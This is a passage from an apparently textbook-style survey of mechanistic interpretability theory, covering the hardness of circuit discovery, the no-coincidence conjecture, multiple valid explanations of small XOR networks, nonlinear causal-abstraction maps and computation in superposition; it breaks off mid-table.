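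Deciding whether certain input bits settle the decision regardless of the rest is coNP-complete for networks with hidden layers. A "no" has a short proof, namely a setting of the other bits that changes the decision, but a "yes" may not have one. Deciding whether some set of at most k bits settles the decision is complete for a higher class, Σ₂ᵖ, because even checking a proposed set is hard.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the neurons inside a network rather than its inputs. Their networks are also multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks in all the examples so far, and some of their proofs use binary inputs and outputs. They call a network circuit *sufficient* for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when we remove all the other neurons. The table gives some of their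 results for known inputs and for every possible input.

| What we want to find or check | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that impose another input's output when we copy in their activations from that input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
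| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Neurons active above a threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another | Polynomial time | Open |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron that we know it needs | Polynomial time | Open |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP. A circuit that has to work on all inputs is harder to find than one that only has to work on known inputs, because we can't verify it by running it on a few of them. With 100 input bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains *interpretability illusions*, in which a simplified version of a network matches the original on a test set but not on other inputs.

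Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,000. For some hard problems, an algorithm can avoid searching through so many combinations, and its running time rises steeply only with the size of the solution. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for finding sufficient circuits, even if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. They also rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit.

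The XOR network from the beginning shows why testing neurons one at a time isn't enough. On the input (1, 1), removing either hidden neuron changes the output, so both seem essential. But removing both gives 0, the same output as the full network. In a larger network, the effects of removing any group of neurons might cancel out like this, and the number of groups doubles with every neuron we add.

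The problem in the last row of the table is easier because its requirements are weaker. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit *quasi-minimal* if we know at least one neuron that it can't do without, even if it contains others that it doesn't need. To find one, we can remove neurons in any order until the output changes, then put the last one back. They argue that a popular automated method by Conmy and colleagues, which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect, is well suited to finding these circuits. That would explain why its results are often useful but include unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

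Most of these hardness results are about finding a small set of neurons, so they depend on neurons being the units of description. They don't rule out a short description of the network in terms of features or algebra. If a behaviour uses 500 neurons but only one direction in the space of their activations, the smallest circuit of neurons could be hard to find even though the behaviour has a simple description.

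### Worst cases and trained networks

A proof of NP-hardness shows that, unless P = NP, every fast method fails on some networks. Such proofs construct these networks instead of training them, as in the vertex-cover example. In practice, programs for solving NP-complete problems often succeed on very large instances, because the instances people care about have structure the programs can use. Adolfi and colleagues point out that their NP-complete problems can be translated into satisfiability, the problem for which these programs are most developed. Their hardest problem, finding a small circuit that works on all inputs, can't be translated this way unless widely held assumptions are wrong.

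They accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are a problem for the methods, but they have other possible explanations. The methods might be poor, or the behaviours might have simple descriptions that don't correspond to neurons and other standard components. To tell these explanations apart, we need networks whose algorithms we already know.

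Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that someone can use cryptographic methods to disguise how an AI model works. This is a serious limit for anyone inspecting a network that an adversary has tampered with. It is less relevant to ordinary training, which doesn't reward a network for being hard to read.

### Does every surprising circuit have an explanation?

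Worst-case results are weak evidence about typical circuits, so a result about random circuits would help. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a conjecture about them. It is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The center wants to explain why trained networks make far fewer errors than random ones.

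The conjecture is about *reversible* circuits, in which the output of each gate determines its input. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore permutes the 2³ⁿ possible strings, so no two inputs give the same output. The circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ = 4ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect 4ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ such outputs. The probability of none at all is about

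(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(4ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, we would expect 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation π, and meets two conditions:

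- For every circuit with property P, there is an explanation of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no explanation that V accepts.

The conjecture is thus essentially that every circuit with this very unlikely property has a fairly short explanation in the same description language. The formal statement is slightly weaker because it doesn't require π to be a natural account of the circuit's structure.

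An explanation doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different strings of those 2n bits matter, so we expect just one output ending in n zeros, and the probability of none rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the observation that the first n bits don't change, because some such circuits have property P and may have no other structure. It will therefore also accept some circuits without the property. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

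The Alignment Research Center chose property P after simpler ones failed. It first considered the property of outputting 1 on every input, but in some natural collections of random circuits most members have a constant output, so finding a circuit with this property isn't surprising. V could also check for it by trying a few random inputs. A circuit that lacks P, however, typically violates it on only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs, so random testing takes too long when n is large.

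The main objection is that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. Gödel showed that some provable statements have extremely long proofs in a given system. Moving to a stronger system shortens some proofs but not others. Simple programs can also run for a long time and then stop for no apparent reason. There are probably similar facts about circuits.

Surprising facts like these are usually put down to luck, because we could have looked at many similar facts. For example, there are 1,024 statements of ten bits, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Property P is meant to be too unlikely for this explanation. Circuits of the size that the Alignment Research Center suggests have n² layers of n gates. For n = 30, specifying such a circuit takes fewer than a million bits, so there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 of them. The probability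 of property P is about exp(−2³⁰), or roughly 2^−1,550,000,000, so we wouldn't expect even one of these circuits to have it by luck.

This answers the simplest form of the objection, but the calculation treats each circuit as a random shuffle. A circuit can also have the property through a mixture of structure and chance, like the circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged. There may be endlessly many kinds of partial structure, and it isn't clear that one algorithm could recognise them all without also accepting too many random circuits.

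We probably won't know soon whether the conjecture is true. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short proof that it does, and the conjecture would be true as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property. Given that rarity, disproving the conjecture would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which would settle perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

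Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find explanations. It is compatible with the results of Adolfi and colleagues, because NP-complete problems also have short answers that are easy to check and hard to find. The explanations also wouldn't need to make sense to people. The Alignment Research Center wants to use them in automatic checks, such as detecting when a network produces an output for an unusual reason. It also says that the explanations probably can't rely on convenient assumptions, such as that features are directions in the space of activations.

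### Random networks instead of random circuits

Dunbar and Aaronson take a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. A random reversible circuit's outputs on different inputs are almost independent, which makes property P very unlikely. They ask when the outputs of a neural network with random weights are also almost independent.

They consider very wide networks without biases, whose weights are scaled so that the values inside neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Let k be the correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs, before the nonlinearity σ. In the next layer, the correlation is

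C(k) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(u)²],

where E means the average, and u and v are standard normal variables with correlation k. If k = 0, this becomes E[σ(u)]² / E[σ(u)²]. Uncorrelated values therefore stay uncorrelated only if σ has an average of zero.

ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2, so C(0) = 1/π. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three applications of C. The correlation keeps rising towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation instead decays to zero exactly when σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero, provided that neither input is a multiple of the other. Tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric around zero, and ReLU with 1/√(2π) subtracted both meet these two conditions on σ.

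Subtracting a constant from every activation has the same effect as changing the biases in the next layer. Networks with ordinary and shifted ReLU can therefore compute the same functions if we allow biases, but different functions are typical when the weights are random. Whether random networks are simple or complex thus depends on how we write the network down before choosing its weights at random.

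The theorem is also weaker than the corresponding result for reversible circuits. For a fixed set of inputs, it shows that the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially as the network gets wider, whereas for reversible circuits the dependence is exponentially small. The theorem also relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. A polynomially small error is still far larger than a probability like exp(−2ⁿ), so the theorem can't show that a property is that rare.

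Dunbar and Aaronson then state a conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and say they have no view on whether it is true. The property to be explained is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. If the outputs behave as if random, each is negative everywhere with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one such output on average, and again about 37% of random networks should have none. The conjecture can't be true in this form, because it requires an explanation for every network with the property and no explanation for 99% of random networks.

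The conjecture is easy to repair. If we look only at the first n/2 positions of the output, we expect 2^(n/2) outputs to be negative in all of them, and the probability that there are none falls to about exp(−2^(n/2)). The repaired conjecture would still be about untrained networks. It could help us judge how surprising a trained network's low error is, but whether that error has a short explanation depends on the weights that training produces.

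## Searches for every algorithm a network can be said to run

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding even one small circuit in a network can be intractable. But in a tiny network, a computer can try every circuit and every way of reading it as logic, and count how many explanations pass researchers' tests. Méloux and colleagues ran such searches on networks that compute XOR and other simple functions of two bits.

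### Two strategies and their tests

They divide interpretability methods into two strategies. The first, "where-then-what", starts by looking for a circuit within the network that behaves like the whole network. The researcher judges a circuit by how often its output differs from the network's, and calls it *perfect* if it never does. The researcher then interprets the circuit by giving each neuron a logic gate and a cutoff, so that activations above the cutoff count as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation is *consistent* if applying each neuron's gate to its input bits always gives that neuron's own bit.

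The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Its criterion is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A mapping between neurons and intermediate values is perfect if the IIA is 1 for every intermediate value.

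### How many explanations pass

The main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are about 262,000 ways to keep or drop its 18 connections, and the search found 85 perfect circuits among them. Each circuit has 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on this network. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Both have perfect mappings, 159 in total.

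Wider networks have more explanations. As the hidden layers of networks trained on a single gate grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit-first numbers are also lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

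Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number. With three neurons per hidden layer, it fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then levelled off. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall, since a network with more tasks has fewer neurons to spare for each. This is encouraging for large networks, which do many things at once. But they are also much wider, and we can't tell from the experiments which effect would be larger.

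Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so training isn't the source of the ambiguity.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They searched only the part from the first layer of three neurons to the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the full network has at least as many. The result shows that ambiguity can persist with realistic data. It is weak evidence about larger networks, because the part they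 searched is about as small as the XOR networks.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) examines when a circuit is unique, again using small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalizing large weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Task complexity was also a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. If so, a network can have thousands of perfect circuits but only one way of computing its answer.

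### How different the rivals are

Whether these numbers are worrying depends on how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list some of the explanations for another XOR network of the same size, which has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of the circuits has 24 interpretations, and the first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron. The first assigns NOT p and the second assigns q AND NOT p, where p and q are the bits of the two neurons that feed into the output neuron.

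| Input bits | p | q | NOT p | q AND NOT p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only in the last row, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could produce it by running the circuit on (0, 1) and giving q's neuron the activation it has on (1, 1). The output would then support one interpretation over the other. The circuit-first criterion does not decide such cases because it covers only states that occur on ordinary inputs. If we count interpretations as the same whenever they give every neuron the same bit on all four inputs, the 24 reduce to six.

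The differences between these six all come from the cutoffs. For example, one neuron in the first hidden layer has a cutoff of −0.003 and computes "not both" in 12 of the 24 interpretations, and has a cutoff of 0.321 and computes "neither" in the other 12. Both can be right only if its activation is highest when no bits are on, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are. The activation therefore roughly encodes how many input bits are on, much like h₁ in the textbook XOR network, and each cutoff discards part of that count. A language with three-valued variables could replace the two interpretations of this neuron with one.

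The algorithm-first search is stricter. It tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network and rejected 52 of them. The other four have 12 perfect mappings, but two of these formulas are the other two with some intermediate values negated, so only six mappings are distinct. All six use the OR and the AND of the inputs, or their negations, and none uses "A but not B". The explanations of this network therefore differ mostly in where they locate the values and whether they include redundant steps. The first XOR network is a better example of explanations that propose different algorithms, since its two candidates compute different intermediate values.

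Even when two mappings differ only in where they place the parts of a formula, the difference can reveal something that the Boolean language misses. The first hidden layer has three neurons, a, b and c. Both mappings of the simplest formula place "not both" in b, but one places "A or B" in a and the other places it in c.

- If it is in c, then running the network on (0, 0) with c's activation from (0, 1) must give 1.
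- If it is in a, then running it on (0, 1) with a's activation from (0, 0) must give 0.

In both cases, a has its activation from (0, 0) and c has its from (0, 1). Only b differs, so b must cause the different outputs. But both mappings give b the same bit on (0, 0) and (0, 1), since neither input has two 1s. So the network must use a difference in b's activation that neither mapping records. For example, a and c might each add 1 to a running total when one input bit comes on, while b subtracts 1.

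Méloux and colleagues set out to test whether the criteria allow more than one explanation. A search limited to Boolean explanations can show that they do, because a richer language would still include all the Boolean ones. But the number of explanations found is a poor measure of our uncertainty about a continuous network, because a single graded quantity can appear as many different arrangements of gates.

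### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

The mappings so far assign each intermediate value to particular neurons. Features may instead be directions spread over many neurons, so researchers often first apply an alignment map to a whole layer. They translate the layer's activations into new coordinates, swap one coordinate between two inputs, and translate the result back. In *distributed alignment search*, the usual method, the map is a rotation or a similar linear function, trained to maximize the IIA.

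Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
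- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so that no information is lost.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output, with enough to spare for the construction below.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

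A map for XOR shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the algorithm stores x₁ and then outputs 1 if the stored value differs from x₂. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and the map sends the network's hidden state on input i to the coordinates (i, i). The first coordinate represents the stored value, where 1 and 2 mean "0" and 3 and 4 mean "1", and the second coordinate is the spare one.

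If we run the network on (0, 1) and swap in the first coordinate from (1, 1), we get the pair (4, 2), which no input produces. According to the algorithm, the stored value is now 1 and x₂ is still 1, so the output should be 0. We can choose which hidden state the map assigns to (4, 2), so we pick one that makes the rest of the network output 0. Once we do the same for the other 11 mismatched pairs, every interchange intervention gives the right answer.

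We could fit a different algorithm by changing only the meanings of the first coordinate and the table of hidden states. The map contains the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes little beyond keeping the inputs distinct and being able to produce both outputs. In the general proof, each coordinate also identifies the whole input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.

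The assumptions exclude some networks. The textbook XOR network has the same hidden state, (1, 0), for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map could recover x₁ from it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always give different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore rounding. They also acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail, because the last layer of a language model may be so narrow that some words can never be the most likely output.

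### What happens when the map has to be learned

The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. The simplest uses the neurons as they are, the next is linear, and the most complex are reversible neural networks.

The first task was *hierarchical equality*, in which the network receives four vectors and has to decide whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the early layers much better than the third when the maps were linear. With a nonlinear map of ten layers, the same algorithm fitted every layer of the network almost perfectly. A researcher might therefore conclude that the network has finished the two comparisons by the third layer if they used linear maps,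 but not if they used the nonlinear one. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

However, not every algorithm was easy to fit. One candidate copied the first vector and did the rest in a single step, and its IIA stayed around 50% with all the maps. Sutter and colleagues think the nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm, because the hidden layers seem to contain the first vector. A map of limited size can therefore fail to fit some candidates even when the theorem guarantees that an unrestricted map would fit them.

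The second task was *indirect object identification*. Given a text like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then uses that order to choose a name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a series of language models whose developers published versions from throughout training. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two largest learn the task.

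A nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of all four sizes when their weights were random. These models can't do the task, so they fall outside the theorem, which assumes the network can. The map must have supplied the missing ability. The fit was worse for the two small models after training, perhaps because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

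The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A nonlinear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, and a map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. So training changes something that a simple map can detect, even though the most complex map fits equally well before and after.

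These maps also worked on sentences they had not been trained on, so they were not just lookup tables for the training examples. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The map had probably learned how to handle particular names, whereas the algorithm is supposed to work for any name.

### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. The rock's exact physical state keeps changing, so if we want it to implement an automaton that goes from state 1 to state 2 and back, we can label its first physical state "1", the next "2" and the one after that "1". As with the map for XOR, the match comes entirely from how we choose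 the labels.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe David Chalmers's 1996 reply. Chalmers considered automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a physical system must have parts that correspond to those components and affect one another in the same way. Labelling the rock's history doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't establish what would happen if one part of the rock were in a different state.

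Interchange interventions test this kind of "what if", and the maps of Sutter and colleagues pass them. The maps also give each variable its own coordinate, but that coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer in an arbitrarily complicated way, so it is unclear whether it counts as a part of the network. Their result is otherwise weaker than Putnam's, because the network already has to give the right outputs. The theorem therefore makes it trivial to claim that a network uses a particular algorithm for a task, but not that it performs the task.

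Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of allowed translations. A system implements an algorithm if some translation in that class turns the system into one that the algorithm abstracts. To show how much a translation can change, they describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate values. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs match, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so overwriting D₁ doesn't change the output.

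Let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise. B₂ is then 1 exactly when the second pair match. If we describe the circuit with D₁ and B₂ instead of D₁ and D₂, it seems to compare each pair and then compare the results. But to change the result for the first pair in this description, we have to fix D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that uses only the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues use the example to ask whether the original circuit really implements the step-by-step algorithm. It would be odd to say that it does, since nothing in the circuit uses the value that is supposed to be the first step.

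They also discuss three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The coordinates in the proof by Sutter and colleagues easily meet the first condition, because each one identifies the whole input. The second is harder to meet, because the network has to use the information without help from the map.

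### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps rules out the construction in the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the map finds. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem for *subspace patching*, which swaps the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions. In Sutter and colleagues' summary of the argument, a swap can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature the researcher is looking for.

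A network with three internal values, r, u and w, shows how this can happen. On ordinary inputs, r and u both equal a feature that is either +1 or −1, and w is always 0. The output is the sign of r + 2w, so on these inputs it is computed from r alone, and u has no effect.

Suppose the feature is −1 in the current input and +1 in the other, and we patch the direction in which u and w increase equally. This changes u + w from −1 to 1 and leaves u − w at −1, so (u, w) goes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes the sign of −1 + 2, which is positive, just as if the feature had changed. The reverse patch works too, so this direction has a perfect IIA even though it doesn't include r. Patching u or w alone doesn't change the output.

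Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they are illusions depends on the definition of causality. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also pointed out that the explanations still allow researchers to predict and control behaviour. In the example, patching u and w does control the output. But setting both to zero to remove the feature would leave the output unchanged, because r still carries the feature. Makelov and colleagues are therefore right that a successful patch doesn't show how the network normally works, though researchers can steer a network without knowing this, as Wu and colleagues argued.

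### Restrictions that have a justification

The simplest restriction is to map variables only to whole neurons. The results of Godfrey and colleagues give some reason to do this where an elementwise nonlinearity acts. But this restriction is often too strict. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained on hierarchical equality found no good match between the algorithm and groups of neurons, but found one after rotating the activations.

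The case for linear maps is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can read in one step a quantity that lies along a direction, but might need several layers to compute a complicated function of the same activations. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability a decent heuristic for what a later part of a system can easily use. The Pythia results fit this argument, since the linear maps improved along with the model. Sutter and colleagues found these results suggestive but could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

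Some networks are also known to represent information nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, can store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly, but much of the research they cite assumes linearity and so would probably have missed such cases. Linearity is a reasonable default for language models, but explanations don't by definition require it.

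Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input is easier to justify, because it needs no assumption about how the network stores information. An algorithm for choosing between two names should work for names that were absent when the map was trained. A lookup table has no entries for those names, so it would fail this test, as the nonlinear map did. Using new sentences with the same names is a much weaker test, because a flexible map can pass by learning to do the task itself.

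Comparing with an untrained network is useful for the same reason. If a type of map reaches 100% on a model with random weights, reaching 100% on the trained model is no evidence about what training produced. This comparison rules out the eight-layer map for the largest Pythia model, but not the linear one. It can't detect the problem that Makelov and colleagues raised, which depends on how the trained network uses the direction.

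Choosing the simplest explanation that passes is harder to justify. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for omitting any component. In the example with r, u and w, this would expose the mistake, because swapping only r also changes the output.

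## Networks that compute many logic functions on shared neurons

Méloux and colleagues could assign a logic gate to each neuron in their small XOR networks, though the assignment was almost never unique. But a network can compute more logic functions than it has neurons by spreading each function over many neurons and using each neuron for many functions. Researchers call this *computation in superposition*. A list of gates and their locations would describe such a network poorly, even if the network computed only logic functions.

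### The AND of every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider a network that receives m bits, at most s of which equal 1 at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair, which takes 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs.

Their construction can use far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are on. To find x₁ AND x₂, we average all the neurons that read both x₁ and x₂. Suppose there are four of these, and they also read a few other inputs:

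- A reads x₁, x₂ and x₃.
- B reads x₁, x₂, x₄ and x₇.
- C reads x₁, x₂ and x₅.
- D reads x₁, x₂, x₆ and x₈.

| Inputs that are on | A | B | C | D | Average | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₄, x₇ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

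These neurons also receive other inputs, which cause the errors. If few inputs are on, only a few of the four neurons are affected, and a cutoff of ½ gives the right answer. In the last row, so many inputs are on that the average is the same as for a true AND.

If each of 1,000 neurons has a 1/10 chance of being connected to any given input, about ten neurons are connected to both inputs in a pair. When three inputs are on, the average reading across these neurons is 1.1 if both inputs in the pair are on, 0.2 if only one is and 0.03 if neither is. When eleven inputs are on, including only one from the pair, the average reading rises from 0.2 to 1.

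These averages depend on how many inputs are on, but not on how many there are in total. The same 1,000 neurons would give the same average readings for 10,000 inputs, but about 2,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs of inputs would share no neurons. The network therefore has to grow with the number of inputs to avoid such pairs, but it can grow very slowly.

### How many neurons are enough, and how many are necessary

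Hänni and colleagues require that, for each pair, a fixed weighted sum of the neurons comes within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. They prove that, for a fixed s, on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons are enough. If the inputs are in superposition, as they might be inside a larger network, the construction needs about √m/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These formulas describe how the number of neurons grows with the number of inputs, but give little information about networks of ordinary size. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of inputs.

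*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound for a different task. The network must be able to compute any ordered list of q ANDs, given the right weights. The proof is a counting argument, like Shannon's for Boolean circuits. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists, which is on the order of q log q bits.

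For example, 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, and specifying an ordered list of 1,000 of those pairs takes about 18,900 bits. If all the weights are in one square matrix, the network needs at least 49 neurons with 8-bit weights, or 98 with 2-bit weights. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight needs on the order of √(q log q) neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only slightly more.

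| Task | Inputs on | Errors allowed | Neurons, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary inputs | At most s | Less than ε per output | (log m)⁸/ε² are enough |
| All pairs, inputs in superposition | At most s | Less than ε per output | √m/ε² are enough, ignoring logarithms |
| Any list of q ANDs, inputs and outputs in superposition | At most 2 | None after rounding | √q · log q are enough |
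| Any list of q ANDs | 2 | Wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the test inputs | √(q log q) are necessary |

The constructions for all pairs can fall below Adler and Shavit's lower bound because computing "all pairs" is a single task, so the weights don't have to store a list of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also don't count the weights that read out each answer, whereas Adler and Shavit require the answers to fit back into the same small number of neurons.

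Gate counts usually ignore three things that matter here. One is how much error is allowed, which can be misleading when most of the correct outputs are 0. If 1,000 ANDs are chosen from 499,500 possible pairs of input bits, a network that always outputs 0 is right for 99.8% of the inputs with two bits on. Adler and Shavit's bound therefore counts errors only on inputs where both bits of a chosen pair are on.

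The number of neurons needed also depends on sparsity, or how few inputs are active at once. Extending their construction from two active inputs to s multiplies the number of neurons by about s · 2ˢ · log m, and for s = 10 the first two factors alone come to 10,240. They note that without any limit on s, even modest savings in a single layer would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption in complexity theory. The third factor is the number of bits per weight, since the lower bound on neurons would fall if each weight could store more information.

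### The solution that training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task to see what they would learn. Most had 100 inputs, with three on at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons, followed by a trained layer of weighted sums that read out the ANDs. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but these were typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, rather than 1 and 0. Every neuron therefore read every input and contributed to every output.

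To see how this works for x₁ AND x₂, we can sort the neurons into four groups by their weights on these two inputs. The table shows each group's activations with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

| Group | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Neither on | Only x₁ on | Only x₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
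| R | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(P + S − Q − R) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

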